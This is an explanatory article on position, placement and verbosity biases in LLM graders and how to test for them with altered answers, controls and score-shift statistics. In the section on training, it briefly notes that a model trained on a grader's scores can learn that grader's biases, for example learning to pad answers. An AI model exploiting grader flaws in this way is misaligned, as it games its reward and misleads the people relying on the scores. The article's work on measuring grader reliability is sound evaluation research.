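# How answer order, phrase placement and length change the scores given by LLM graders

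## How language models grade answers

To grade an answer with a large language model, a program sends the model a prompt containing the question, the answer and some instructions, then extracts the mark from the text the model generates. Researchers and companies use models this way to score other models' answers, to produce training signals for new models, and to mark students' essays and short answers. A *grader*, also called a judge or an autograder in papers, is the model together with its prompt and its *rubric*, the written criteria or score descriptions that the prompt tells the model to apply. The same model with a different rubric is therefore a different grader, and may behave differently when tested.

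An LLM grader's scores can depend on *superficial features*, which are properties of an answer or its presentation that the assessment should not reward. The same answer may win a comparison when it comes first and lose when it comes second. Its score may also change when its main point moves to the end or when someone pads it with words that add nothing. The size of these effects varies a great deal with the model, the prompt and the answers.

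### What goes in and what comes out

*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) used a simple prompt to grade short science answers with the open-weight model Qwen 2.5-72B. The prompt first tells the model that it is an expert grader, then gives the question, a correct reference answer, the student's answer and a list of permitted labels. The most detailed version has five labels: 0 for correct, 1 for contradictory, 2 for partially correct, 3 for irrelevant and 4 for "non domain". The model must reply with one label and a brief justification. The numbers only name categories, so a move from 3 to 4 does not mean that the answer got better or worse by one point. Many other graders return a mark on a true scale, such as 1 to 10.

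Many graders receive less than this. A request for a travel blog post about Hawaii has no single correct answer, so there may be no reference answer to supply. The rubric may be one sentence that mentions helpfulness and accuracy, or it may describe in detail what earns each mark. Some prompts ask for the explanation before the score, and others ask for it after. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that an explanation written after the score cannot have influenced it, because a language model writes from left to right.

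### The grading formats

One of the sample questions in the paper by Deng and colleagues is "What is the function of the mitochondria?" Suppose that a student answers:

> Mitochondria make most of the cell's ATP, which supplies its chemical energy. Mitochondria lie in the cytoplasm. Each mitochondrion has two membranes.

The first sentence answers the question. The other two are true, but nobody asked for them.

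In *single-answer marking*, which papers call pointwise scoring, the grader receives a question and one answer and returns a mark. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) uses a standard prompt that requires a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10. A biology teacher might prefer a rubric with one point for saying that mitochondria supply energy and one for naming ATP. Either way, the grader has no second answer for comparison, so the mark depends on the standard that the rubric and the model together provide.

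In *pairwise comparison* the grader receives the same answer alongside another one, perhaps "Mitochondria release energy from food in a form that the cell can use." It returns A, B or a tie. The verdict is relative, so the winning answer may still be poor. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of answers. A class of 30 students yields 435 pairs, or 870 comparisons if the teacher runs every pair in both orders. Zheng and colleagues gave this growth as the format's main drawback. They also noted that single-answer marking may miss subtle differences between two answers, and that its marks are likely to fluctuate more when the underlying model changes. Wang and colleagues tested a hybrid prompt that shows two answers together but asks for a separate score from 1 to 10 for each, and the answer with the higher score wins.

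In *answer matching*, the grader is given a reference answer, here a sentence stating that mitochondria generate most of the cell's supply of ATP. The grader only has to decide whether the student's answer agrees with the reference, so the remarks about cytoplasm and membranes should make no difference. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this task from grading without a reference. Without a reference, the grader must work out whether a response belongs to the set of all correct answers to the question, rather than whether it is equivalent to a single known answer in the context of that question.

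Grading an answer is often much easier with a reference answer to compare it to. Chandak and colleagues had DeepSeek v3 grade another model's answers to hard competition-style mathematics problems. They measured its agreement with a rule-based checker using Scott's π, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when two graders always agree. DeepSeek v3 scored 0.72 without reference answers and 0.98 with them. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, compared with DeepSeek's 671 billion, scored 0.97 with reference answers. Some answers are easier to grade without a reference, though. If a question asks for any graph that contains a cycle, checking the student's graph for a cycle is simpler than checking whether it has the same structure as a reference graph.

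Graders often combine these formats. The five-label prompt above includes a reference answer but allows partial credit, and Zheng and colleagues included a reference solution in some of their pairwise prompts for mathematics. Describing a grader by what it receives and returns is therefore safer than relying on the name of its format.

### One answer, altered

To find out whether a superficial feature affects the score, a tester makes an *altered answer*, a copy of the original with one controlled change, and submits both to the same grader. For order, the tester leaves the text alone and changes only the place of the answer in the prompt. The mitochondria answer gives these versions:

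| Change | What the grader receives |
|---|---|
| None | Mitochondria make most of the cell's ATP, which supplies its chemical energy. Mitochondria lie in the cytoplasm. Each mitochondrion has two membranes. |
| Order | The same text, as answer B instead of answer A |
| Placement | Mitochondria lie in the cytoplasm. Each mitochondrion has two membranes. Mitochondria make most of the cell's ATP, which supplies its chemical energy. |
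| Length | The original text, followed by: In other words, the ATP that the cell uses for chemical energy comes mostly from the mitochondria, which lie in the cytoplasm. |

An *order effect* is a change in the verdict when the student's answer moves from first to second. It can arise only when a prompt holds more than one answer, as in pairwise comparison or batch grading. To make fewer calls to the model, Deng and colleagues also wrote a batch prompt, which contains several students' numbered answers and an instruction to grade each independently. The model returns one label per student, and each label could be affected by the answer's position in the batch.

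A *placement effect* is a change in score caused by moving the ATP sentence to the end. The example sentences repeat the word "mitochondria" so that they still make sense in the new order. If the second sentence had begun with "They", the move would have left the pronoun with nothing to refer to, and the score might have dropped because the writing was clumsier.

The padded version has 44 words, twice as many as the original. The added sentence repeats two facts already in the answer, so it is *padding*, text that adds nothing the assessment should reward. A change in score between the two versions is a *length effect*. Placement and length effects can both occur in any of the formats.

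For a grader that returns marks, the size of each effect is the *score shift*, the altered answer's score minus the original's. If the original gets 7 out of 10 and the padded copy gets 8, the shift is +1. Pairwise verdicts and yes-or-no matches are coarser, so they can miss small effects. A grader might slightly favour long answers and still return "match" for both versions, because the preference is too small to change the verdict. Whether a shift counts as a fault depends on what the assessment is meant to reward.

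### What papers mean by "position"

Papers on graders use "position" for three things, and a single prompt can contain all of them. In the mitochondria case, "position" could mean whether the student's answer is A or B, whether the ATP sentence comes first or last within the answer, or whether the rubric lists "2 points" above or below "0 points".

Most papers, including Zheng and colleagues' and *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), use "position bias" to mean bias from the order of the answers. To measure it, Norman, Rivera and Hughes show a grader each pair of answers in both orders and calculate how far the share of verdicts for the answer in position A is from one half.

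The position of a statement within a text is a newer concern. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) explicitly distinguish it from the order of candidates. They changed one sentence in each of a set of Wikipedia passages, for example by inserting a negation, and varied how many sentences came before and after it. Seven models then rated how similar each changed passage was to the original, from 0 to 100. Rating similarity differs somewhat from marking a student's answer, but the study still tests placement, because the same change appears at different positions.

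The order of the score options in a rubric can matter even when the grader receives only one answer. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, treated a rubric as a multiple-choice question in which the model picks the best-fitting description. They gave six open-weight models a five-point rubric and listed the options in ten different orders, so that each score appeared in each position twice. A model that ignored the order would choose each position 20% of the time. On human-written stories and on news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option 26% to 28% of the time, while Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 29% to 31% of the time. The larger GPT-OSS-120B chose the first and last options close to 20% of the time each. Whether a grader favours a position, and which one, therefore varies by model.

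Those modest-looking percentages can still change which answer wins. Xu and colleagues found that when several models had answered the same prompt, reordering the rubric changed the top-scoring answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. They also found that when a prompt asks for several marks at once, such as coherence, surprise and relevance for a story, the order of the criteria shifts the marks. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) likewise reports that scores change with the order of the rubric and with the labels used for the scores. It recommends trying less usual designs, such as listing scores from high to low or labelling them with letters.

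Rubric order is part of the grader's instructions, while answer order and statement placement are part of the material being graded. A tester measuring the effect of answer order or statement placement should keep the rubric in one fixed order. Otherwise, a score change caused by the rubric could be mistaken for an effect of the answer.

### Where people use graders

The best-documented use of LLM graders is in benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models. Norman and colleagues list several benchmarks that depend on graders, including AlpacaEval for following instructions and WildBench for requests from real users. They also point to hundreds of documented cases of companies using graders to evaluate their own products. Dev, Sloan and colleagues at the research organisation RAND built software for testing graders, described in *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), and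 tried it on safety benchmarks, where the grader decides whether a model has produced harmful content or helped with a harmful task. Most of those verdicts are yes or no. The graders proved more fragile when they had to mark school students' argumentative essays from 1 to 6.

Developers also use graders' scores to train models. A developer can have a model write several answers, have a grader score them against a rubric, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Xu and colleagues link the growing interest in rubrics to this use, since it allows training on tasks where no program can check whether an answer is right. A grader's biases have wider effects in training than in a benchmark because the model can learn them. If padding earns higher scores, for example, the model can learn to pad.

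In education, language models grade answers in both experiments and working systems. Deng and colleagues tested their short-answer grader on an existing set of science questions with human marks, but had not yet tried it in a live course. It agreed with the human label 76% of the time when choosing between correct and incorrect, but only 57% of the time with all five labels. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) describes a more elaborate system at the assessment company Acuity Insights. It marks short written responses to workplace-style and classroom dilemmas in a test of skills such as teamwork, used mainly to give students feedback. A language model first identifies relevant features in the response, and a separate statistical formula turns them into a score from 1 to 5. The company built the system on 26,571 responses from 910 students, all marked by trained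 people. Because the formula sets the final mark in such a design, shifts in score also depend on how it weighs each feature.

### Where the terms come from

Programs graded essays long before large language models existed. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) began using its essay scorer, e-rater, in 1999, according to Attali and Burstein (2006) in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*. Such programs mostly added up countable stand-ins for good writing, including rare words and length, and Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, showed that long, grand-sounding nonsense could earn top scores. Walsh and Ivan recount early studies in which repeating sentences or paragraphs raised an essay's score, and *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014) reports that ETS later had e-rater flag repetitive essays and send them to human raters. Language models raised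 the same concern about flawed grading. In May 2023 Wang and colleagues reported a "positional bias" in GPT-4 and ChatGPT, and a month later Zheng and colleagues published the paper that introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions for chatbots. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons, leaving out ties, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. The paper also gave two of the faults their usual names. *Position bias*, a phrase researchers had applied to multiple-choice questions as early as 1984, is a grader's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. *Verbosity bias* is the tendency to favour longer answers even when they are less clear, less accurate or otherwise worse than shorter ones. The definition mentions quality because a longer answer is sometimes better.

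## When a changed score is an error

Exam boards often write several versions of the same exam so that students who sit it early can't tell later students the questions. A student should get about the same mark on any version. If equally able students score lower on one of them, that version is at fault. Similarly, if two copies of an answer differ only in something the assessment doesn't reward, an LLM grader should give them the same score. Any difference between the scores carries no information about the student.

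Dev and colleagues built this principle into their testing software. The software adds blank lines, extra spaces or indentation to a response, paraphrases it, or makes it longer or shorter while keeping the facts. Each time, the grader should return the original score. On students' essays and on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful content, the four graders did worst after the changes to layout. The evidence is weak because the test used only ten responses from each benchmark. Still, score changes caused by layout are the clearest errors, since hardly any rubric gives marks for blank lines.

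The software also rewrites responses to break the rubric, which should change the verdict. Stability under harmless edits is necessary but not enough, because a grader that gave every answer 7 out of 10 would pass every equivalence test. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures both how often a verdict stays the same after a harmless edit and how often it changes after an edit that alters the correct verdict. Seven models judged whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, and human annotators decided which edits mattered. At settings where the models were steady, their verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of meaningful ones. The models were better at detecting a broadened claim than one that had lost its hedges.

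### Reliability, validity and bias

Exam designers have long described these problems in terms of reliability and validity. *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), from the American Educational Research Association and two partner bodies, defines *reliability* as the consistency of scores across repetitions of a testing procedure. It defines *validity* as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use. Validity therefore depends on how the scores are used, so a grader's marks might be valid as a measure of biology knowledge but not of writing skill.

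The knowledge or skill that a test is meant to measure is its *construct*. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, describes two ways a test can fail to measure its construct. The test may leave out part of the construct, or its scores may vary for reasons unrelated to the construct, which Messick calls *construct-irrelevant variance*. For example, a science test written in difficult prose gives poor readers marks that are too low, and a reading test gives marks that are too high to anyone who already knows the passage. Similarly, a grader that rewards padding gives marks that are too high, and one that overlooks a correct statement because it comes last gives marks that are too low.

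Some errors are random and some are systematic. If a grader's marks vary for no good reason, they are unreliable. A mistake in an answer key, however, produces the same wrong marks every time. The *Standards* treats such systematic errors as a threat to validity, not reliability.

Suppose that a tester pads five answers and the score shifts are +1, −1, +2, −2 and 0. They average zero, so padding is no way to gain marks, but any single mark could be off by a point or two. With another grader the shifts are +1, +1, +2, 0 and +1. They average +1, and a student who pads can expect to profit. In simplified form:

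score = merit + bias + noise

Averaging many scores reduces the noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point and the errors are independent, the average of 16 scores has a standard deviation of 0.25 points. A bias of +1 point stays the same no matter how many scores are averaged.

Papers on LLM graders do not always use these terms this way. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) links random error to reliability and systematic error to validity, as the testing literature does. It later discusses position and verbosity bias as failures of reliability, because small changes to the input can produce a different result.

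The same grading error can reasonably be called unreliability or bias, depending on what counts as a repetition. Take a grader that always prefers the answer it sees first. If a program shuffles each pair, each answer has an even chance of coming first, so the verdict is effectively random and the grader is unreliable. If the program always puts an established model's answer first and a new model's second, the new model loses every time, and the grader is biased. A claim that a grader is reliable therefore needs to specify whether the order, the wording or nothing varied between repetitions.

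### Why a repeatable grader can still be wrong

The easiest check on a grader is to run it again on the same input, which measures repeat-run noise. A grader that fails this check has a problem, but one that passes may still be biased. Norman and colleagues point out that a grader that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable while having the largest possible position bias. Its flip rate would be 100%, since every swap would change the winner. They also found two real graders that were almost perfectly repeatable but had a marked preference for one position.

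A common way to make verdicts more consistent is to lower the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. In earlier studies that Norman and colleagues cite, graders repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. However, a grader that repeats its verdicts more often at a lower temperature can still be just as affected by the order of the answers.

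Statistics borrowed from exam research can also mislead. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) examines one called KR-20, which is high when answers that satisfy one item on a yes-or-no checklist also tend to satisfy the others. Zhu wrote 210 short science answers, so the correct verdict on every item was known in advance, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each answer against a ten-item list. On the 180 answers with usable output, KR-20 was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. Because a perfect grader would also have produced a KR-20 of about 0.52, that value was not evidence that the model had graded poorly.

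The KR-20 coefficient depended mostly on the answers being graded. In simulations with the error rate fixed at the 4.72% that Zhu had measured, it ranged from 0.01 when the answers were of similar quality to 0.68 when they differed widely. Zhu concludes that a claim about the grader itself requires either known correct verdicts or a deliberate change to the grader, such as rewording its prompt. Testing for the effect of superficial features requires somewhat less, because the tester only needs to know that both copies of an answer deserve the same score, not whether that score is 6 or 7.

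### When length and organisation should count

A grader that gives longer answers higher marks may be grading correctly, since a student who explains three causes of a war will usually write more than a student who explains only one. Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that extremely short replies did badly in *MTalk-Bench*, a benchmark for AI models that hold spoken conversations, but that extra length past a certain minimum often brought repetition or digression.

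Organisation raises the same difficulty. Essay markers are supposed to consider where the main claim appears and whether each paragraph leads to the next. A grader that gave a well-ordered essay and a scrambled copy the same mark would be failing to apply part of the rubric.

Evaluators need to decide what the assessment measures before they alter anything. Messick concedes that what counts as irrelevant is "a tricky and contentious issue". In his example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas might reasonably count as irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge. But the same skill is relevant in a test of "mathematical power", a broader goal that American mathematics teachers had defined to include both knowledge and communication.

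The size of an edit also doesn't show whether a changed score is an error. Chen and colleagues note that changing a word or two, such as "some" to "all", can alter the correct verdict on a claim, while rewriting a whole paragraph may not. Making a text more formal should affect a judgement of its tone, but not a judgement of whether its claims fit the evidence.

Placement can go either way:

- **Placement should count.** A nursing exam asks for a handover note, and the rubric gives marks for putting the most urgent problem first. A note that leaves the patient's falling blood pressure to the last line deserves a lower mark than one that opens with it.
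- **Placement should not count.** If a biology quiz asks the mitochondria question and gives a mark for naming ATP, the sentence about ATP earns that mark wherever it appears.

Moving one sentence to the end should lower the score in the nursing exam but not in the quiz. Walsh and Ivan had to decide which changes should affect the score in their workplace-style test. Writing exams normally reward spelling, grammar and structure, but this test was supposed to measure skills such as teamwork, so they classed all three as irrelevant. One question asked how two quarrelling project leaders could have planned better with their group. Walsh and Ivan had a language model rewrite one answer from roughly the reading level of a final-year school student to that of a second or third grader, and both versions scored 4.6 out of 5. That is the right result for a test of teamwork, but in an essay exam it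 would suggest that the grader was ignoring the quality of the prose.

Score changes caused by length are harder to classify as errors, because almost any expansion adds something. The longer versions in Dev and colleagues' software keep the same facts but add explanation, and a rubric that rewards explanation could justify a higher mark for them. Repeating a sentence is more clearly padding. Published comparisons of longer and shorter answers need controls to separate padding from real content, which a raw correlation between length and score lacks.

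Some rubrics are too vague to show whether a changed score is an error. If the grader is told only to pick the more "helpful" answer, a tester can report that extra explanation raises the score but has no basis for calling this an error until the rubric is more specific. The rubric can also be wrong. A teacher who wants only facts marked but asks for "clear, well-organised answers" has told the grader to respond to placement.

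### How human markers compare

People also tend to choose longer answers. Du and colleagues had volunteers and paid workers compare pairs of spoken replies, and gave similar comparisons to three models that can process audio. They measured length preference as the share of choices for the longer reply minus the share for the shorter one.

| Who compared the replies | Chose the longer reply | Length preference, in percentage points |
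|---|---|---|
| People | 56.5% | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o Realtime | 57.1% | 14.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.0% | 4.1 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | 58.6% | 17.3 |

Du and colleagues compare a preference for longer replies of 12.9% for people with 17.3% for LLM graders and call the difference substantial. But 17.3% is the figure for Qwen-Omni-Turbo alone, the highest of the three LLMs, and Gemini's preference was much weaker than people's. Even the gap between Qwen and people is uncertain, because the 95% confidence intervals for choosing the longer reply overlap (53.6% to 59.3% for people and 56.7% to 60.6% for Qwen). The study also did not control for the quality of the replies. Longer replies may often have been better, so these figures measure preference, not error. They also may not apply to written answers, because the study measured length in seconds of speech.

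Gemini had the weakest preference for length of the four graders, but it was the only one with a statistically significant preference for a position. It chose the top reply 52.4% of the time, while people chose it 49.1% of the time.

An LLM grader may handle spelling errors better than people do. Walsh and Ivan cite earlier research in which human raters gave markedly different scores to texts with and without spelling errors. The average score their own system gave hardly changed when they randomly altered up to 30% of the characters in each answer, enough to make the text barely readable to a person.

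Agreement with people is an imperfect standard for a grader. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors that used only the surface form of two answers, and these reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. A grader could therefore match many human votes without judging the content. The voters may still have considered content, since good answers may also look different from bad ones.

### Rankings and pass marks

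How much harm a bias does depends on who benefits from it and how the scores are used. Suppose Amina's answer deserves 7 out of 10, Ben's deserves 6, and the pass mark is 8.

| How the grader behaves | Amina | Ben | Ranked first | Who passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks only the content | 7 | 6 | Amina | Nobody |
| Adds 2 points to both | 9 | 8 | Amina | Both |
| Adds 2 points to Ben, who padded | 7 | 8 | Ben | Ben |

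A bonus for everyone doesn't change the ranking, because the gap between the two students is still one point, but a bonus for Ben alone reverses it, because the bonus is larger than the gap. (If the students deserved 10 and 9 on a 10-point scale, either bonus would produce a tie, because scores can't go above 10.) Small biases therefore matter most when answers are close in quality, as they often are among the leading models in a benchmark.

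In discussions of fairness, "bias" usually means an error that affects some groups more than others. The National Council on Measurement in Education includes this meaning in its glossary. By that definition the equal bonus is not biased, although a statistician would still call it a systematic error. A grader that rewards padding is biased in this sense if, for example, only some schools teach their students to pad.

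If there is a pass mark, giving every answer the same bonus still changes the outcome. Zhu's grader gave credit for 10.4% of the points that were missing from an answer and denied it for only 0.1% of those that were present, so its scores out of ten were on average 0.46 too high and more answers passed than should have. It made the correct pass-or-fail decision for 90% to 96% of answers, depending on where Zhu set the pass mark between 4 and 7.

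The leniency was also uneven. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so the extra marks a student received depended partly on which question they had answered. An error of this size doesn't change the result for an answer far above or below the pass mark, but it does for one that deserves half a point less than a pass. A tester whose grader decides who passes should therefore include plenty of answers close to the pass mark.

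## Making altered answers and measuring the change in score

Testing a grader for a superficial feature takes a before-and-after experiment on the same answers. The tester:

1. chooses answers from across the score range;
2. copies each one with a single feature changed;
3. checks that the copy still means the same thing;
4. has the grader mark the original and the copy;
5. has the grader mark the unaltered original again, to measure repeat-run noise;
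6. adds some copies that really are worse or better, whose scores ought to change.

Each answer is compared with altered versions of itself, so it doesn't matter that some answers in the sample are much better than others. Steps 5 and 6 are controls. Without them, a changed score might be noise, and an unchanged score might mean that the grader gives nearly every answer the same score.

### Choosing the answers

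Answers with scores at either end of the scale can hide an effect. An answer that already has 10 out of 10 can't gain a mark from padding, however strongly the grader favours length. In Ayyagari's *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro gave ten models' answers to MT-Bench questions an average of 9.58 out of 10. Padding those answers would have left almost no room for a detectable rise.

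Walsh and Ivan avoided this problem by dividing their 1-to-5 scale into ten equal bands and, for each of 30 questions, drawing up to two answers at random from each band. This gave 545 answers rather than the possible 600, because the system never used some of the bands for some questions. They had used simulation to set a minimum of 500 answers, enough to make the 95% confidence interval for the standardised effect (explained below) less than 0.2 wide.

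This method needs no human marks because it sorts answers by the grader's own scores. However, some answers land in the top band partly by luck, and these will tend to score lower when graded again, even if nobody has altered them. Answers in the bottom band will likewise tend to score higher. These shifts roughly cancel across the whole range, but a tester who wants to compare strong answers with weak ones should regrade the originals after selecting them.

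### Editing by rule and rewriting by model

A rule is a fixed operation that a program applies to the text. *BabelJudge* (2026) uses five rules, which cut the last sentences, shuffle the sentences, alter the numbers, delete names, and repeat sentences. Only repeating sentences tests padding, since it makes an answer longer but no better. The rules rely only on spaces, sentence endings and digits, so the same code works in many languages. Rules are also easy to reproduce. Those in *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) change only spelling and punctuation, and anyone who runs the program with the same random seed gets the same edits.

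However, a program that follows a rule can't check whether the result still makes sense. Deng and colleagues used software that swaps words for supposed synonyms, and it turned "The motor will go on" into "The alarm will go off". The grader accepted the first answer and was right to reject the second, because the question was about a motor. Synonym swaps lowered the grader's accuracy more than any other edit they tried, but at least some of that drop was caused by faulty edits rather than by the grader.

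A language model can make changes that no simple rule can, such as explaining a point at greater length or putting it in plainer words. But it rarely changes only one thing. When Walsh and Ivan had GPT-5 mini rewrite answers to different reading levels, the originals averaged 54 words and the six sets of rewrites averaged between 42 and 49. Comparing a rewrite with its original therefore mixes the effect of reading level with the effects of length and any other changes GPT-5 mini tends to make when it rewrites. Comparing two rewrites with each other removes much of this problem. Walsh and Ivan compared two sets that averaged 48 and 49 words but were more than five school grades apart in reading level, and the average scores were 3.10 and 3.22.

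Models also add content when told not to. Chen and colleagues asked one to pad scientific claims without changing their meaning, and it inserted phrases like "as is well known", which assert something that was not in the evidence. For 31 of the first 46 padded claims, at least two of the three human annotators judged that the padding had changed how much was being claimed. Three revisions of the prompt failed to fix this. A program that rejected any text containing a listed phrase reduced the number to 5 of 46.

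Even then, the annotators couldn't agree on whether describing something more precisely changes what a sentence claims. Chen and colleagues discarded all 92 of their length edits but kept 96 of the 98 that changed layout, tone or word order. Length is probably the hardest superficial feature to alter without changing the meaning. Where the assessment allows it, repeating existing sentences by rule is the safer way to pad an answer, though it is cruder than the padding students and models write.

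### Checking that the meaning survived

Most testers with hundreds of altered answers will want a model to do the first check. *perturber* (2026), a tool for altering text, used one model to write the alterations and another, Llama 3.3 70B, to compare 313 pairs of original and altered texts. Llama judged the meaning to be the same 67% of the time when the edit was supposed to preserve it, and 15% of the time when the edit was supposed to change the content. The lower second rate shows that Llama wasn't simply approving everything. About a third of the edits meant to preserve meaning failed the check, so a tester who skipped it would have kept many doubtful copies.

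A checker can also look good because the edits were tiny. *perturber* therefore measures how much of the text changed, with 0 meaning identical. The median was 0.13 for edits to single characters and up to 0.52 for rewriting by a model. These measurements also revealed two bugs in the editing software.

*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) describes a workbench for testing graders. It discards any altered answer that fails its check, and it lets the tester choose separate models for writing the edits, checking them and grading. Using separate models is a sensible precaution, since a model that writes a subtle error into an answer may well miss the same error when checking it. People should still read a sample of the altered answers, and preferably all of those edited for length.

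### Grading twice

The grader should score the original and the copy in separate calls, with the same model version, prompt, rubric and settings. The tester also has to decide beforehand how to handle replies that the program can't read as scores. In one of Ayyagari's early trials, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts were unreadable until Ayyagari forced the model to reply in a fixed format. If longer answers produce more unreadable replies, dropping them will distort the result.

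Then the tester grades the unaltered originals again, even at temperature 0, because a grader's verdicts can still change between runs. Ayyagari ran four graders ten times each at temperature 0 on one cloud platform. On pairwise comparisons from the Arena-Hard benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs.

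Marks also vary between runs when LLMs grade one answer at a time. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three LLM graders marked 15 Thai bar-exam answers three times each at temperature 0. Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement that equals 1 when all the marks match, was 0.998 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

Higher temperatures add much more noise. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), the typical spread of five marks for the same response was 0.07 points at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay graders run at temperature 0.7, attributes between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs to that temperature setting, depending on the grader. A tester should therefore measure noise at the temperature the grader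 will use in practice.

Noise also matters less for averages than for individual scores. *ListQA* (2026) re-scored three models' answers to 9,045 questions five times, with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. The score varied for 10% to 14% of the answers, but each model's average never moved by more than 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The noise figure has to match the comparison. If the tester compares one original score with one altered score, the right baseline is the share of answers whose score changes between two runs on the same text. The share that changes at least once in five runs will be larger and would make a real effect look like noise.

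A grader that gives consistent verdicts when re-run on the same input can still change them after edits that should make no difference. Hassell and colleagues tested the small model Gemma 3 4B on Search Arena, a set of paired answers to questions that need a web search. The model changed its verdict on at most 0.4% of plain re-runs, but it changed 14% to 16% of its verdicts after such edits.

### Changes that ought to matter

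Since a useless grader that never moves would pass every test so far, the last control uses edits that should change the score.

Walsh and Ivan shuffled the answers so that each one was paired with the wrong question. The average score fell from 3.11 to 1.69 when the new question tested a different skill, and to 2.38 when it tested the same skill. General insensitivity therefore doesn't explain why changes to spelling or vocabulary hardly affected their system's scores.

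On MT-Bench, Gemma 3 4B was the steadiest of the three graders that Hassell and colleagues tested. Its score changed by more than a point after only 2% to 3% of harmless edits, but it lowered its score for only about half of the deliberately worsened answers. The other two graders, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, changed their scores more often after harmless edits and lowered them for 63% to 69% of the worsened answers. On school mathematics problems, Gemma graded 90% of the original answers correctly but noticed only about 10% of the planted faults.

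Chen and colleagues found the same pattern among individual graders. Llama 4 Scout kept its verdict after 98% of harmless edits but changed it after only 9% of meaningful ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept its verdict after 92% of harmless edits and changed it after 56% of meaningful ones, so a tester who looked only at stability would choose Llama 4 Scout.

A tester can also keep the answer the same and reverse the grading criterion. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) did this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, using 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark in which clinicians wrote criteria for each reply. The grader, Qwen2.5-7B, decided whether each reply met a criterion. Another small model, Mistral-7B, then rewrote the criterion to mean the opposite, and the grader judged the same reply again. The verdict flipped, as it should, only 16.8% of the time for replies from a Gemma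 model and 32.2% of the time for replies from a Llama model.

These numbers are hard to interpret because reversing a criterion should change the verdict only if every reply must meet exactly one of the two versions. Suppose that the original is "recommends the vaccine" and the reversal is "advises against the vaccine". A reply that never mentions vaccines fails both, so a grader would be correct to give the same verdict twice. Most of the unchanged verdicts were cases where the grader called the criterion violated both times, which happened for 82.4% of the Gemma replies and 64.7% of the Llama ones. Bagaria and colleagues checked by hand that the meanings had been reversed, but a reply can fail both versions even when their meanings are opposite.

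Their companion experiment is cleaner. For each of 493 criteria, Mistral-7B wrote one reply meant to satisfy it and one meant to violate it.

| Verdicts on the two replies | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both correct | 37.7% |
| Both wrong | 17.8% |
| "Satisfied" both times | 21.7% |
| "Violated" both times | 22.7% |

Random guessing would put about 25% in each row, so this grader did only somewhat better than chance. Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that part of the poor result may be due to Mistral-7B, which had to write replies that really satisfied or violated medical criteria. The models also ran at temperature 1, so simply re-running them would have changed some verdicts. Qwen2.5-7B is a small, old model by late 2026 standards. The result is a good reason to run this control on any grader, but weak evidence about how a current large one would perform.

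How often a grader detects damaged answers also depends on which model damaged them. When Hassell and colleagues switched the model that wrote their edits, the share of harmless edits that changed a verdict moved by half a percentage point on average, while the share of damaged answers detected moved by 7.5 points. Detection rates from two studies are comparable only if the damage was about equally obvious in both.

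### From scores to a result

For single-answer marking, everything starts from the score shift, the altered answer's score minus the original's. (Pairwise comparison has a measure of its own, the flip rate.) Take an invented test in which 200 padded answers produce these shifts:

| Score shift | Answers |
|---|---|
| +1 | 40 |
| 0 | 150 |
| −1 | 10 |

The *mean score shift* is the sum of the shifts divided by the number of answers:

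(40 × 1 + 150 × 0 + 10 × −1) / 200 = 30 / 200 = +0.15

The *share of scores changed* is 50 out of 200, or 25%. It measures how often padding changes a score, while the mean measures how much padding raises scores on average. If 25 scores had gone up and 25 had gone down by the same amount, the share would still be 25% but the mean would be zero.

A *confidence interval* shows how precisely the test has pinned down the mean. It depends on the standard deviation of the shifts, which here is 0.48. Dividing that by the square root of the number of answers gives the standard error:

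0.48 / √200 = 0.034

The 95% interval is then 0.15 ± 1.96 × 0.034, or about 0.08 to 0.22. It excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the rise.

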